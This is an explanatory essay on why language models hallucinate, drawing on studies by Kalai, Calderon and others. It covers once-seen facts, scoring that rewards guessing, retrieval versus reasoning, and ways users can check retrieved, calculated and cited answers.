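In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked three models for the title of his dissertation, each invented a different one, and two also named the wrong university.

Their explanation, which they develop further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), begins with next-token prediction. During training, a model learns how people write about birthdays because that pattern occurs constantly, but no pattern predicts a particular person's birthday. A model that has learned the form but not the date can still write a fluent sentence, and it will assign some probability to many dates.

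The argument compares writing a correct statement with judging whether a statement is correct. One can use a model as a judge by accepting statements to which it gives a high enough probability. A model that rarely wrote false statements would then also be good at telling true ones from false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, it can't be, so it must also make errors when it writes. Under simplifying assumptions, this gives

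share of invented answers ≳ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

The share of facts that appear only once in a sample of text indicates how many are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others, just as a naturalist who keeps seeing new species has probably not seen them all. The theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely invent the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

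The result assumes that a model's probabilities roughly match its training data. Later training can change that, so not every model must invent facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain, but most benchmarks give no credit for declining. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing.

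When wrong answers are penalized, a model should guess only if it is likely enough to be right. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average. Guessing is therefore better than declining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), or 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how much credit they would get for declining. The models declined more often as the credit rose. But at the level equivalent to a penalty of 3, all four would have scored higher by declining every question, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct.

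Missing facts cannot explain all these errors. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on Wikipedia facts to failures to recall stored facts. Both explanations can be true, since Wikipedia covers its subjects better than the web covers most people's birthdays. In either case, readers cannot tell from the output alone whether it is based on a stored fact.

### Lookups as steps in reasoning

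Evidence that a model retrieved facts doesn't rule out that it also reasoned, as research on grokking shows. Wang and colleagues found that small transformers learned a general procedure for answering two-hop questions, which still required looking up both facts. The reasoning consisted of using the first fact to choose the second lookup.

Large models can also combine retrieved facts, whether or not they ever grok, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Dallas and Austin. So the point applies to them in principle, though Llama 3 8B combined newly learned facts with old ones far less reliably than the small transformers combined facts they had been trained to combine.

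The reversal curse also resembles the small transformers' trouble with second facts they had not practised. A network may store a fact only in the place where training required it, while a person who learns a fact can usually recall it in either direction.

Limited capacity may lead larger models to learn general procedures. Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on increasing amounts of real text. The models memorised details of individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they memorised less and relied more on reusable patterns. The researchers call this change "grokking", although they compared models trained on different amounts of text rather than following one model that generalised after a long delay.

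Text that looks like reasoning can also help a model retrieve facts from memory. Calderon and colleagues tested models on facts that required no chain of inference. Thinking still helped models designed for it to recover 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. For facts that they had apparently not stored, the figure was only 5–20%. This fits Kambhampati's comparison of the chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, at least for simple factual questions.

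### Checking three kinds of answer

A model asked for the height of Mount Everest probably relies mostly on retrieval, because the figure appears in many documents. If it errs, it will likely repeat a widespread figure that is wrong or out of date. The smaller model in Ruis and colleagues' study answered 29,029 feet, the traditional figure, although China and Nepal had announced a new measurement of about 29,032 feet in 2020. Asking again is a poor check, since the model will probably repeat the same number. Looking in a current reference work is better, as is giving the model a recent document and asking it to use the figure there.

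Suppose a hall costs £340 to hire, plus £12 for each of the first 80 guests and £10 for each guest after that, and a model is asked the price for 137 guests. The model is unlikely to have seen this sum, so it probably relies mainly on a learned procedure, helped by stored arithmetic and partial rules. The correct answer is £340 + £960 + £570, or £1,870. A model might apply the £10 rate to every guest and answer £1,710, or get a multiplication wrong.

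The user can check the method by changing the question slightly, such as by adding a 138th guest, which should add exactly £10. For a longer calculation, the model should write a program and run it, and the user should check that the program applies the right prices. Supplying the hall's price list prevents the model from inventing a price, but the model may still apply the discount incorrectly.

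Finally, suppose someone asks a model for a reference to the first study of earthworms on a small island in the Faroes. The model probably generates most of the answer from patterns. Its training data contains enough references for it to get the format right, but this one may appear there only once or not at all. The model may invent a paper, attach a false title to a real author, or cite a real paper that contains nothing about earthworms.

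Asking the question several times in separate conversations can expose an invented answer, as it did with Kalai's birthday. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, keeping an answer only when two attempts agreed reduced errors but also discarded some correct answers. A model can also repeat the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct. To check a cited paper, the user has to find it in a library catalogue or the journal's records and read the relevant passage.

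Supplying documents helps most with this kind of question, because the model can read the reference instead of reconstructing it from its weights. The reversal problem also largely disappears, because models can use a fact in their prompt in either direction. But a search may return the wrong papers, and the model may still credit a paper with something it doesn't contain. The user should ask for the exact passage and page and check that they appear in the document. The user should also tell the model to report when none of the documents answers the question.
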